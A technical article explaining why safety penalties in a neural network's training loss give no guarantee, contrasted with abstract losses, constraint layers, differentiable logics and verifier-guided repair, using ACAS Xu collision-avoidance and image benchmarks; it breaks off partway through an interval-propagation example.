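# Correct-by-construction training of neural networks: penalties in the loss compared with guarantees from architecture and program code

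## What does it mean for a trained network to meet a specification?

Correct-by-construction training is a family of methods for building neural networks that provably obey a stated rule, for example that a collision-avoidance system never clears an aircraft to hold its course while another approaches head-on at close range. The more common approach is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty grows when the network breaks the rule, so training pushes the network towards obeying it. Correct-by-construction methods aim instead to prove that no permitted input leads to a violation.

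A neural network is a function f_w : ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ, where w stands for all its adjustable numbers, called weights. Most of the networks in this field work layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets, and sets every negative entry of the result to zero. This last operation is called ReLU (rectified linear unit), and the output layer skips it. A classifier's answer is usually the class with the highest output score.

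Training chooses w. The designer collects N examples, each an input xᵢ with the desired answer yᵢ, picks a loss function ℓ that measures how far the output lies from that answer, and runs an optimiser to find weights that make the average small:

(1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss is a sum over a finite list of inputs, so outputs on other inputs don't affect it. Even on a listed input, a bad output can have little effect on the sum if thousands of other outputs are good.

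A specification has a different logical form. It pairs a precondition P, which picks out a set of inputs, with a postcondition Q, which the output must satisfy. A network meets the specification when

for every x: P(x) implies Q(x, f_w(x)).

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines the verification problem for neural networks as deciding a statement of this kind, with a Q that depends only on the output. Because the statement covers every input that satisfies P, a single counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies P but breaks Q, makes it false, however rarely that input occurs in practice. P normally describes a region with infinitely many points, so passing any number of tests doesn't prove the statement.

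### ACAS Xu

The oldest benchmark for neural network verification comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers used a lookup table that maps sensor readings to manoeuvres, but the table needs over 2 GB of memory, a lot for certified avionics hardware. An array of 45 small neural networks approximates the table in under 3 MB. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested a new verification algorithm on a prototype of these networks and wrote down ten properties that researchers have reused ever since.

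Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading ψ, and the speeds of the two aircraft, v_own and v_int. It returns five scores, one for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn is 3.0. The previous advisory (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which of the 45 networks runs. Every network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons.

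Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because a continuous function can have faults between the simulated points. Their algorithm searched for a counterexample to each property on every network the property covers. It proved six of the ten properties on all the networks they cover. It proved φ₁ on 41 networks and timed out on the other four, and it timed out on the only network φ₇ covers. Property φ₂ failed on 35 of 36 networks, and φ₈ failed on the only network it covers.

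Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *ART*, summarise these results by counting 36 of the 45 networks as reported to violate at least one property and nine as safe, and others have repeated the count. Nearly all the violations concern φ₂. In these cases the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The φ₈ violation was a real discrepancy with the lookup table, which simulations had also shown, and the remedy was to retrain. The nine "safe" networks include the one on which φ₇ ran out of time, so for that network "safe" meant only that nobody had reported a counterexample, which is weaker than a proof.

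A proof can show that a network meets a written specification, but the specification itself may be wrong. The φ₂ episode illustrates this limit, which no method in this field removes. *Spec2Weights* (2026), a paper on certifying small networks that language models write, notes that a network can be certified against an outdated tax schedule as readily as against the current one.

### Safety and accuracy

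Two of the ACAS Xu properties show why a designer has to track safety and accuracy separately. In the original networks the lowest score marks the best advisory. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, reverse this so that the highest score wins, as in most classifiers. Under their convention property φ₃ reads as follows, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

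- Precondition P: 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960.
- Postcondition Q: the score for clear of conflict is not the highest of the five.

Under φ₃, the network must not answer "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the aircraft. The property does not specify which of the four turns is right. A network that returned "strong left" for every input would satisfy φ₃ but would be useless as a collision-avoidance system. Safety therefore does not imply accuracy, and the network still has to learn from training data which permitted answer to choose.

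A network can also classify an input correctly and still violate the specification. Property φ₂ applies when the intruder is distant and much slower (ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60) and requires that clear of conflict does not receive the lowest score. Leino and colleagues imagine a network that returns the scores 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500 on such an input, with clear of conflict first in the list. If the advisory with score 900 is the correct one, the network has classified the input correctly but violated φ₂, because clear of conflict has the lowest score.

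In ACAS Xu, the ranking of advisories below first place can change the manoeuvre. Because the sensors are imperfect, the system assigns a probability to each state the aircraft might be in. It multiplies each advisory's score in a state by that probability, adds up the results across states and picks the advisory with the largest total. A badly misplaced score in one possible state can therefore change which advisory is picked, even if it was not the top score in that state.

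In the φ₂ example, a network could have been both accurate and safe because the property does not rule out the correct advisory. Other properties can conflict with the training labels. Property φ₈ permits only two advisories, clear of conflict and weak left, for the inputs it covers. If the training label for one of those inputs were any other advisory, no network could satisfy both the label and the property, and the designer would have to decide which takes precedence.

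### Local robustness

Many specifications in the literature are not specific to one domain and require that small changes to an input not change the network's answer. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to x and to every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. In the general form, the precondition is that x′ lies in the box of radius δ around x, and the postcondition is that the label at x′ equals the label at x.

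Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a network cannot learn this property from data alone, because the definition covers inputs outside the data set. Robustness also varies considerably from point to point within one network. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs on one ACAS Xu network. At the first, they found a label-changing perturbation within δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025. At the fifth, they proved robustness up to δ = 0.1, which took about four hours, compared with six seconds for δ = 0.01.

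Local robustness covers far fewer inputs than a property like φ₃, because it applies only to small neighbourhoods of chosen points. The Collision Detection benchmark, in which a network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, has 500 such neighbourhoods, each a separate property. According to Lin and colleagues, the network published with it satisfies 328 of them. A global version, which bounds the change in output between any two nearby inputs, requires reasoning about two copies of the network, and Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks. Researchers also work around data points because, for images, nobody has a mathematical definition of the set of realistic inputs, so they approximate it with small regions around the examples they have.

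The usual summary figure for image classifiers is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no permitted perturbation changes the label. If a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly and a proof exists for 50 of those 80, its certified accuracy is 50 per cent. The network may also be robust on some of the remaining 30 images, where the proof method was too weak to establish it. The figure therefore depends on the prover as well as the network, and is a lower bound on the share of test images for which the network is both correct and robust. It applies only to the test images and is no guarantee for new ones.

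### Where a guarantee can come from

A designer who wants a network to meet a specification can change the loss, the architecture, or the code around the network, or use an external verifier after training.

Changing the loss changes what training optimizes but not the network's structure. An ordinary penalty on measured violations generally doesn't prove that outputs will satisfy the constraints once the network is in use. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026) gives this limitation as the reason for stricter designs. An abstract loss can provide a proof, because the training program computes it on a set that contains every output the network can produce for inputs satisfying P. If that loss is zero, the property holds.

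A more direct approach is to design the architecture so that the network cannot produce forbidden outputs. In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) insert a trainable layer that enforces affine constraints (linear conditions with a constant term) on the output. They prove that these constraints, which may depend on the input, hold for all inputs.

Code around the network can do a similar job for a classifier that is already trained. Leino and colleagues append a self-correcting layer, which checks each output against the specification and reorders the scores if they break it.

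An external verifier, such as Reluplex, takes a network's trained weights and a specification and returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer, without changing the network. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in the worst case. Verification has still improved considerably in practice. The original ACAS Xu runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a competition in which the same benchmark had 186 instances, each with a limit of 116 seconds.

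Every one of these proofs relies on the method being sound, which means that it never declares a false property proved. A sound method may give up without an answer, which is inconvenient if it happens often, but an unsound method can certify a faulty network that is then put into service. The competition's scoring reflected this difference by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. Every instance in one benchmark, SoundnessBench, had a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug in the tool.

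The results suggest that this worry arises in practice. Under the strict rule for accepting counterexamples, Kaulen and colleagues recorded incorrect or incomplete results from three of the seven ranked tools. Most came from SobolBox, a sampling tool whose positive verdicts are, by its own description, unsound. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, the number of affected tools rose to five. They had added the tolerance because replaying a counterexample on different hardware sometimes produced a slightly different output that no longer violated the property.

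Proofs typically treat a network as exact mathematics, but the deployed program rounds its numbers, and the rounding depends on the precision and order of its operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such features of the deployment environment and change behaviour accordingly. The networks misled every verifier tested. The experiment shows that a proof about real numbers may not hold for the running program, though not that ordinary networks often fail this way, since these were designed to mislead verifiers. The paper's argument also applies to interval analysis, the technique behind many abstract losses, so moving the proof from an external tool into training does not solve the problem.

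### Two senses of "correct by construction"

Researchers use "correct by construction" and similar phrases for results of different strength. Lin and colleagues call their networks correct by construction because training minimises an abstract loss, and a loss of zero proves the property. Training does not always reach zero. It did for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, but on Collision Detection it settled in a local minimum, with 481 of the 500 properties certified. Leino and colleagues use "safe-by-construction" for a network that satisfies its specification whatever its weights, provided that the specification does not contradict itself at the given input. In surveying earlier work, they also class ordinary penalties as safe-by-construction learning, while noting that penalties guarantee nothing.

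Separate names avoid the confusion. A *conditional guarantee* is a proof that depends on what training achieves. With L(w) for the abstract loss, it has the form

if L(w) = 0, then for every x: P(x) implies Q(x, f_w(x)).

A *guarantee for all weights* is a proof that somebody makes once, for the architecture or the surrounding code, before any training takes place:

for every w and every x: P(x) implies Q(x, f_w(x)).

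The difference matters when the network is retrained. A conditional guarantee applies only to one particular w, so after further training on new data someone must recompute the loss and confirm that it is still zero. A guarantee for all weights survives retraining, but it also holds for a network with random weights that has learned nothing. Such a network, built to satisfy φ₃, would never return "clear of conflict" in the head-on encounter, but its choice among the four turns would be arbitrary.

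## Why does a safety penalty in the training loss give no guarantee?

A penalty treats the specification as one more quantity for training to reduce. Let v(w, x) measure how far the network with weights w violates the specification at input x, with v = 0 where the network complies. For the ACAS Xu property φ₃, v could be the margin by which the score for clear of conflict exceeds the best of the other four scores, or zero if it does not exceed it. Training then minimises

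J(w) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · (1/M) · Σⱼ v(w, zⱼ)

The inputs z₁, …, z_M satisfy the precondition. The positive number λ sets the weight of the mean violation against the task loss.

A low value of J does not prove that the network meets the specification, for three reasons. The sum leaves out almost every input that the specification covers. Some violation may remain even at the weights that minimise J, if it improves accuracy. And the optimiser may stop before it reaches those weights.

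### Inputs that the sum leaves out

Take the specification f(x) ≤ 0 for every x between 0 and 1, and suppose that training checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Three ReLU neurons are enough to build the function

f(x) = 1000 · [ReLU(x − 0.52) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.55) + ReLU(x − 0.58)].

It equals zero at all eleven checked points, so its penalty is zero. At x = 0.55 it rises to 30.

Random testing can put a limit on how often a trained network violates its specification, but it can't rule violations out. If the network meets the specification on 5,000 fresh inputs, drawn independently from the distribution it will meet in use, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.06 per cent of inputs from that distribution. This is because, if the true probability of a violation were p, the chance of seeing none in the test would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5 per cent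 once p exceeds about 0.0006. The inputs have to be fresh because the optimiser has already fitted the weights to the training inputs.

This result is useful for many products, but it allows about 600 violations per million inputs and does not limit how severe they can be. It also no longer holds if the input distribution changes. Halving the bound requires twice as many samples. The 1.5 million simulated encounters from the earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system would have lowered it to about two in a million if they had been independent and free of failures.

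A network can behave very differently on typical inputs and on the worst input. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained small classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. One of their specifications allows each pixel to change by up to 0.1. If the picture shows a garment, the correct class must still score at least as high as every kind of footwear, and if it shows footwear, at least as high as every kind of garment. A network trained without any penalty complied on 99.9 per cent of randomly perturbed test pictures. An external verifier, which checked all the allowed changes to a picture, proved the property for 19.0 per cent of the pictures it examined. It ran out of time on 1.8 per cent and found a counterexample for the other 79 per cent.

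### The price of a violation

A safety penalty has weaknesses besides sampling, as a problem with a single weight θ and no inputs can show. The problem is to minimise (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ 0. The task loss is smallest at θ = 1, but the constraint forbids positive values, so the best permitted answer is θ = 0.

A quadratic penalty adds λ · max(0, θ)². For positive θ the derivative of the sum is 2(θ − 1) + 2λθ, which is zero at

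θ = 1/(1 + λ).

This is positive for every finite λ, so the minimum always violates the constraint. Close to θ = 0, the quadratic penalty is almost flat, while the task loss still decreases towards θ = 1.

A linear penalty adds λ · max(0, θ) to the task loss. For positive θ, the derivative of the total loss is 2(θ − 1) + λ, so the minimum is at θ = 1 − λ/2 when λ is below 2. When λ is 2 or more, the penalty is at least as steep as the task loss at zero, and the minimum is exactly at θ = 0. In optimisation theory, such a penalty is called exact.

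| λ | Minimum with quadratic penalty | Minimum with linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.9 | 0.345 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0 |

A penalty can therefore enforce a constraint exactly, but only if λ is large enough. The threshold of 2 comes from the slope of the task loss at the constrained solution, which a designer does not know before solving the problem. Averaging the penalty over many inputs raises the threshold. If the penalty in this example were one of 10,000 terms in the mean and the other terms were zero, λ would have to reach 20,000.

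### An optimiser that stops early

Even if λ is large enough that the minimum of J satisfies the constraint, training still has to reach that minimum. If gradient descent starts at θ = 0 with the linear penalty, λ = 3 and a fixed step size of 0.01, the next values of θ are 0.02, 0.0096, −0.0006 and 0.0194, and the sequence keeps crossing the boundary. Smaller steps make the violations smaller, but depending on when the run stops, the final θ may still violate the constraint.

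Local minima are a worse problem, because gradient descent can settle at one that violates the constraint. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, discuss minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. With ε = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6. A linear penalty on the violation, λ · max(0, sin x − 0.5), makes this point the global minimum once λ exceeds about 1.73. However, the penalised objective still slopes down towards π/2 when x is greater than arctan λ. With λ = 10, gradient descent with small steps from any starting point above 1.471 ends at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the violation is 0.5. A larger λ narrows the range of starting points that lead to π/2, but no finite λ eliminates it.

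### Letting training choose the weight

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien criticise a cruder practice, common in deep learning, of adding the constrained quantity itself to the loss with a fixed coefficient, for example c · sin x, whether or not the limit is met. In their example, no value of c gives the right answer. When c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, which breaks the limit. When c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, which meets the limit but performs worse than necessary. They exempt penalties on violations, the kind in J, because classical optimisation theory supports them.

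Two of their objections nevertheless apply to any hand-picked λ. A designer usually finds λ by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. A fixed weight also makes it easy to relax a requirement unnoticed, because lowering λ looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit visibly changes the requirement.

Ramirez and colleagues propose to state the limit and let an algorithm adjust the weight. Their main illustration is the Lagrangian method, which looks for

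min over w, max over λ ≥ 0, of: task loss(w) + λ · (g(w) − ε).

Here g is the constrained quantity and ε is its limit. The algorithm alternates between an ordinary training step for w and the update λ ← max(0, λ + η · (g(w) − ε)), where η is a step size. The penalty weight λ grows while g(w) is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. In the single-weight problem, with g(θ) = θ and ε = 0, the two updates balance only at θ = 0 and λ = 2, so the method finds the threshold that the designer of a fixed penalty has to guess.

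In one experiment, the classifier had to give class "0" an average probability of at least 70 per cent. The researchers tried 20 values spread over six orders of magnitude, both as fixed coefficients and as the step size η in the Lagrangian method. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average probability within one percentage point of the 70 per cent target, but none of the fixed coefficients did. The Lagrangian method reached 84 per cent accuracy at the target, compared with 74 per cent for the nearest fixed coefficient, which overshot it. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a good coefficient between 1 and 2.15. The Lagrangian method added 5.2 per cent to the computing time in this experiment and 1.6 per cent in another.

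The Lagrangian method deals with the choice of λ but leaves the other weaknesses largely unresolved. It can oscillate. The plain version does not converge on the cosine problem, so the researchers had to damp the updates. Their constraints also apply to averages over a data set. A specification that covers every input in a region would need a multiplier for each of infinitely many inputs, so in practice the algorithm uses samples. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a constraint met on the training data may fail on new data. Where the permitted set has a convenient structure, they recommend enforcing it directly, for instance with a constraint layer.

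### Turning a formula into a loss

Many specifications combine several conditions with "and", "or" and "not". A differentiable logic is a set of rules that turns such a formula into a number that gradient descent can reduce. The best-known one, DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics), which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, has three main rules:

- "a ≤ b" becomes max(0, a − b).
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two losses.
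- "A or B" becomes their product.

The condition 5 ≤ f(x) ≤ 10 becomes the loss max(0, 5 − f(x)) + max(0, f(x) − 10), which is 2 when f(x) = 12 and 0 when f(x) = 7. Property φ₃ requires at least one of the four turns to score as high as "clear of conflict". This is an "or" condition, so its loss multiplies the four turns' shortfalls. If "clear of conflict" scores 5 and the turns score 3, 1, 4 and 2, the loss is 2 × 4 × 1 × 3 = 24. It falls to zero once any turn reaches 5.

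Fischer and colleagues proved that the DL2 loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that this is of little use, because in practice the loss is never exactly zero and a value such as 0.01 has no meaning under the theorem. Even a loss of zero on sampled inputs would show only that the formula holds for those inputs.

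Fuzzy logics give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In the version named after Gödel, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, so only the less true condition affects the gradient in that training step. Varnai and Dimarogonas showed in 2020 that no definition of "and" on real numbers can have all three of these properties: both conditions influence the gradient, the result is the same however the conditions are grouped, and "A and A" equals A.

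Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), the logic that Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues tested, gives up the last of these properties. Its values range from −∞ to +∞, and a value of zero or below means that the condition holds. With a and b as the losses of two conditions, it uses

a and b: (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

a or b: −(1/p) · log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)).

These are smooth versions of the maximum and the minimum, and they approach the exact ones as p grows. At finite p, the sign of the result can be wrong. For example, if p = 5 and two conditions both fail with a loss of 0.1 each, the formula for "or" gives about −0.04, which would indicate success. Flinkow and colleagues prove that the sign agrees with the truth of the formula when p is infinite, but they name the lack of a rigorous bound between the loss value and the exact specification as a limitation. Capucci and colleagues connect the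 loss to a graded notion of satisfaction, but only for formulas without quantifiers, so their result doesn't cover "for every x".

### A proof about the loss function

A computer-checked proof can remove mistakes from the translation of a rule into a loss. Chevallier and Whyte used the proof assistant Isabelle for this in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (2022). They had found that an earlier project's published code defined "not equal" differently from its paper and left out one temporal operator. Their loss takes a rule about a sequence of events, a finite path and a smoothing parameter γ. Isabelle checked the proof that, for every rule and path, the loss tends to zero as γ tends to zero if and only if the path obeys the rule. It also checked the formula for the derivative and generated the program code.

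The theorem takes a path as given, so it doesn't show whether a trained network will produce paths that obey the rule. That depends on the training run and on inputs that weren't in the training data. Chevallier and Whyte trained networks to imitate a demonstrated movement while obeying a rule such as "stay out of this circle". In two of their five tests, the learned path still broke the rule slightly because the imitation loss conflicted with it. In one of these tests, the path was not allowed to rise above a line until it had moved far enough to the right, but it crossed the line a little early.

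The size of the loss was not enough to tell which tests had failed. The path that crossed the line early finished with an average rule loss of 0.0207, lower than the 0.0239 for the path that avoided the circle. Losses for different rules are not strictly comparable, and smoothing keeps them above zero even when a path follows the rule.

Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, later made the method more practical by generating code that works with the PyTorch training library, instead of relying on the slow external functions used in the first version. The proof still applies to the loss function, not to the trained network.

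### Searching for the worst input

Adversarial training replaces the fixed inputs zⱼ with inputs that a search finds during training. Around each training example x̂ᵢ lies a box Bᵢ of permitted changes, and the objective becomes

mean over i of [ task loss at x̂ᵢ + λ · max over x in Bᵢ of v(w, x) ].

The search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a point in the box, moves the input in the direction that increases the violation, and moves it back to the boundary if it leaves the box. After perhaps 20 or 30 steps, often with a few restarts, training adjusts the weights to reduce the violation at the point found.

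This covers far more of the box than random sampling does, but it bounds the worst violation from the wrong side:

v(w, x_found) ≤ max over x in Bᵢ of v(w, x) ≤ U(w).

The search gives the number on the left. Even if that number is zero, the maximum may be positive, because the search may have missed the worst input. A proof needs a sound upper bound like U(w), which an abstract loss can provide.

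The choice of logic affects how much the search misses. Suppose the condition is f(x) ≤ 5 and the search starts where f(x) = 3. The DL2 loss max(0, f(x) − 5) is zero there and nearby, so its gradient is zero and the search cannot move. The QLL loss is f(x) − 5, which equals −2 at the start, and its gradient still leads the search towards larger values of f.

The next table gives results from Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues for two specifications. The first is the rule about clothes and shoes. The second requires a classifier of MNIST handwritten digits to keep the correct label when each pixel changes by up to 0.2. The figures are percentages averaged over five training runs. The verifier checked a random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per image.

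| Specification and training | Complied under random changes | Resisted attack with its own loss | Resisted attack with QLL loss | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes/shoes, no penalty | 99.9 | – | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| Clothes/shoes, DL2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| Clothes/shoes, QLL (p = 5) | 99.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| Digits, no penalty | 94.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
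| Digits, DL2 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| Digits, QLL (p = 5) | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

On images of clothes and shoes, the networks trained with DL2 resisted almost every attack that used the DL2 loss, but the verifier found counterexamples for about 32 per cent of the images it examined. An attack that used the QLL loss exposed many of the same weaknesses, so the DL2 attack had been poor at finding them. Training with QLL left fewer than 1 per cent of the images with a known counterexample. A better search for counterexamples can therefore produce a much safer network, but a verifier was needed to confirm the improvement.

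In a related experiment, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (*Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine Learning via Differentiable Logics*) used DL2 to train a digit classifier against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. The classifier resisted 100 per cent of attacks, but verification at the same size of change succeeded for only 73 of the 356 images in the final count (20.5 per cent). For changes of up to 0.2, verification succeeded for 93.0 per cent.

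### The die experiment

The specification for photographs of dice comes from physics. Each picture shows three faces of a die, and the network answers yes or no to whether each of the six faces is visible. Opposite faces are never visible together, so the network must not report both, even when every colour value in the picture shifts by up to ε.

*Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees* (Flinkow and Monahan, 2026) reports work in progress, presented in March 2026. An ordinary network met the constraint on 97.1 per cent of test inputs, but the verifier could prove it for only 20.6 per cent of them at ε = 4/255. The proved share was 51.5 per cent with DL2 and 100 per cent with a new logic. With the new logic, it was still 91.2 per cent when ε was four times as large. Face recognition accuracy fell from 85.8 to 78.9 per cent.

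The 100 per cent figure warrants some caution because the table gives no spread over repeated runs. *Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks* (Flinkow, 2026) showed an earlier version of the table in January, also without a spread. In that version the new logic again reached 100 per cent at 4/255, but DL2 reached 83.8 per cent, compared with 51.5 in the later one. Such a large change for an established method suggests that single runs vary a lot.

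The May 2026 paper by Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues appears to be the full account of this work. Its data set has 340 photographs, 68 of them for testing, and its results are averages over five training runs. For the same constraint at 4/255, the proved share was 12.4 per cent without a penalty, 13.5 per cent with DL2 and 82.9 per cent with the best setting of QLL. A logic that Varnai and Dimarogonas had designed for robot control reached 82.4 per cent, but its results varied more between runs. Accuracy barely changed, at 84.1 per cent with QLL and 83.8 per cent without a penalty. These results still show a large gain over ordinary training, but not the perfect score.

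A network can also satisfy the constraint against reporting two opposite faces by reporting no faces at all. A stricter version requires exactly one face from each opposite pair. Under that version, the proved share was 14.7 per cent with QLL and 6.2 per cent with ordinary training.

### Verifying afterwards and retraining

A designer who trains with a safety penalty can still get a guarantee by checking the trained network with an external verifier and, if the check fails, retraining on the counterexamples until it passes. The guarantee then comes from the verifier's proof, not from the penalty, and it applies only to the set of weights that was checked. This method works only if the verifier can finish its checks and retraining eventually produces a network that passes.

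Verification is hard because each ReLU neuron can either pass its input through or return zero. Fixing which neurons do which makes the network a linear function, and standard methods can check a linear property of it quickly. But k neurons allow up to 2ᵏ combinations, and the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Modern verifiers use branch and bound to avoid checking most of these combinations. They compute a set that contains every possible output for a region of inputs, accept the region if the whole set satisfies the property, and otherwise split the problem into smaller cases. The NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues still applies to the worst case.

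Verifiers now handle the ACAS Xu benchmark far faster than they did in 2017, but image classifiers are still harder to verify. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues deliberately kept their networks small, with two convolutional layers (which apply the same small filter across the picture) of four and eight channels. Verification still took almost nine days of computing time, compared with less than four for training, and the table above shows how many images were left undecided.

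*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) uses a loop to repair networks that violate a specification. A global optimiser searches for the inputs with the largest violations. The program retrains the network with a penalty on each of these counterexamples and doubles the penalty's weight whenever the violation remains. When the search finds no more violations, a verifier tries to prove that the network meets the specification. On 36 ACAS Xu repair tasks, with a limit of three hours each, the loop produced 28 networks with such a proof. The verifier was inconclusive on two tasks, and six ran out of time. The repaired networks typically agreed with the originals on 99.5 per cent of sampled inputs. DL2 training without such a loop succeeded on three of the 36 tasks.

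All 28 successes concern property φ₂, whose violations had turned out to be acceptable. The task for φ₈, the property with a real fault, and a task that combined five properties both timed out. DL2 did better on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, where each of the 100 tasks was to make the network robust around one picture. DL2 succeeded on all 100 and SpecRepair on 88, but DL2's median accuracy was lower, at 61.8 per cent compared with 69.6 for SpecRepair. Penalty training can therefore produce a network that satisfies its specification, but the training does not prove that it does.

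Such a loop is not guaranteed to stop, because each round removes violations at only finitely many inputs, and the new weights may fail elsewhere in the region. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proves that the loop always stops for linear models and single ReLU neurons, but may never stop for ReLU networks with an unbounded input set. The question is still open for ReLU networks with a bounded input set, such as those of ACAS Xu, which is the case that matters most in practice.

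In their theory, there is also a reason to use the worst counterexample in each round, because the loop may never terminate if it uses arbitrary ones. In their experiments, the choice of counterexample made no practical difference to whether repairs succeeded. Repairs of the ACAS Xu networks and a digit classifier were faster when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample, because finding the worst one took more time than it saved by reducing the number of rounds.

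In *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, Wei, Jia and colleagues applied a loop of this kind to five components of computer systems, including a database index and a memory manager. Ordinary networks for four of these components had at least 86 per cent accuracy on normal test data, but scored between 1.6 and 23.2 per cent on test inputs drawn from the specifications. In each round, the Ouroboros system collects several counterexamples and samples more inputs around them. It rejects any network that still fails on old counterexamples before running full verification. It produced a verified network for all five components. The slowest took 474 seconds, and a simpler loop had not finished the same task after 600 seconds.

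These networks take at most 13 input values, so covering the input space with counterexamples is feasible. Wei and colleagues also compared their approach with a penalty computed from a verifier's output bounds. For a database index with 145,000 keys, retraining on counterexamples produced a verified network in four hours, while training with the bound-based penalty had not succeeded after 24. On the five-input ACAS Xu networks, by contrast, Lin and colleagues reached zero abstract loss on all 45, whereas SpecRepair left eight of its 36 tasks without a proof. These two results come from separate experiments, so they do not show which kind of feedback is better.

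## How can a training loss prove a property as well as encourage it?

A proof needs an upper bound on the worst violation, which a search for bad inputs cannot supply. Abstract interpretation, a technique from the analysis of ordinary software, provides one by computing with sets of values instead of single values. It carries the set of all inputs that satisfy the precondition through the network layer by layer, ending with a set that contains every output the network can produce from those inputs. If every member of this final set satisfies the postcondition, the network meets the specification.

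### Passing a box through a network

The simplest sets are boxes, which give each neuron a lower and an upper bound. Write a box as a centre c and a radius r, so that entry j lies between cⱼ − rⱼ and cⱼ + rⱼ. A linear layer with weight matrix W and offsets b turns it into a new box with

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. To see why, take an input c + δ, where each δⱼ lies between −rⱼ and rⱼ. Output i then differs from its centre by Σⱼ Wᵢⱼδⱼ, and the size of this sum is at most Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. Setting each δⱼ to rⱼ or −rⱼ, to match the sign of Wᵢⱼ, reaches that limit. For a single output neuron, the rule is therefore exact.

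A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

If the box before a layer contains the neurons' actual values, these rules ensure that the box after it does too. The first box contains every input that satisfies the precondition, so by induction the last one contains every reachable output. This procedure, interval bound propagation (IBP), takes about as much computation as running the network on two ordinary inputs.

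Lin and colleagues illustrate the rules with a small network for a car. Its inputs are an object's normalised relative speed v, which is positive when the object approaches, and its angle θ in radians. It returns a score y₁ for "report" and a score y₂ for "ignore", and the car takes the action with the higher score. Before training, the network computes

p₁ = v + 0.5θ and p₂ = v − θ,

q₁ = ReLU(p₁) and q₂ = ReLU(p₂),

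y₁ = q₁ − q₂ and y₂ = 0.5q₁ + q₂.

The specification is that the car must not ignore objects in front of it that are stationary or approaching. The precondition is 0 ≤ v ≤ 5 and 0.5 ≤ θ ≤ 2.5, and the postcondition is y₁ > y₂. The untrained network breaks this rule at v = 4 and θ = 1, where y₁ = 1.5 and y₂ = 5.25. The box rules give the following intervals:

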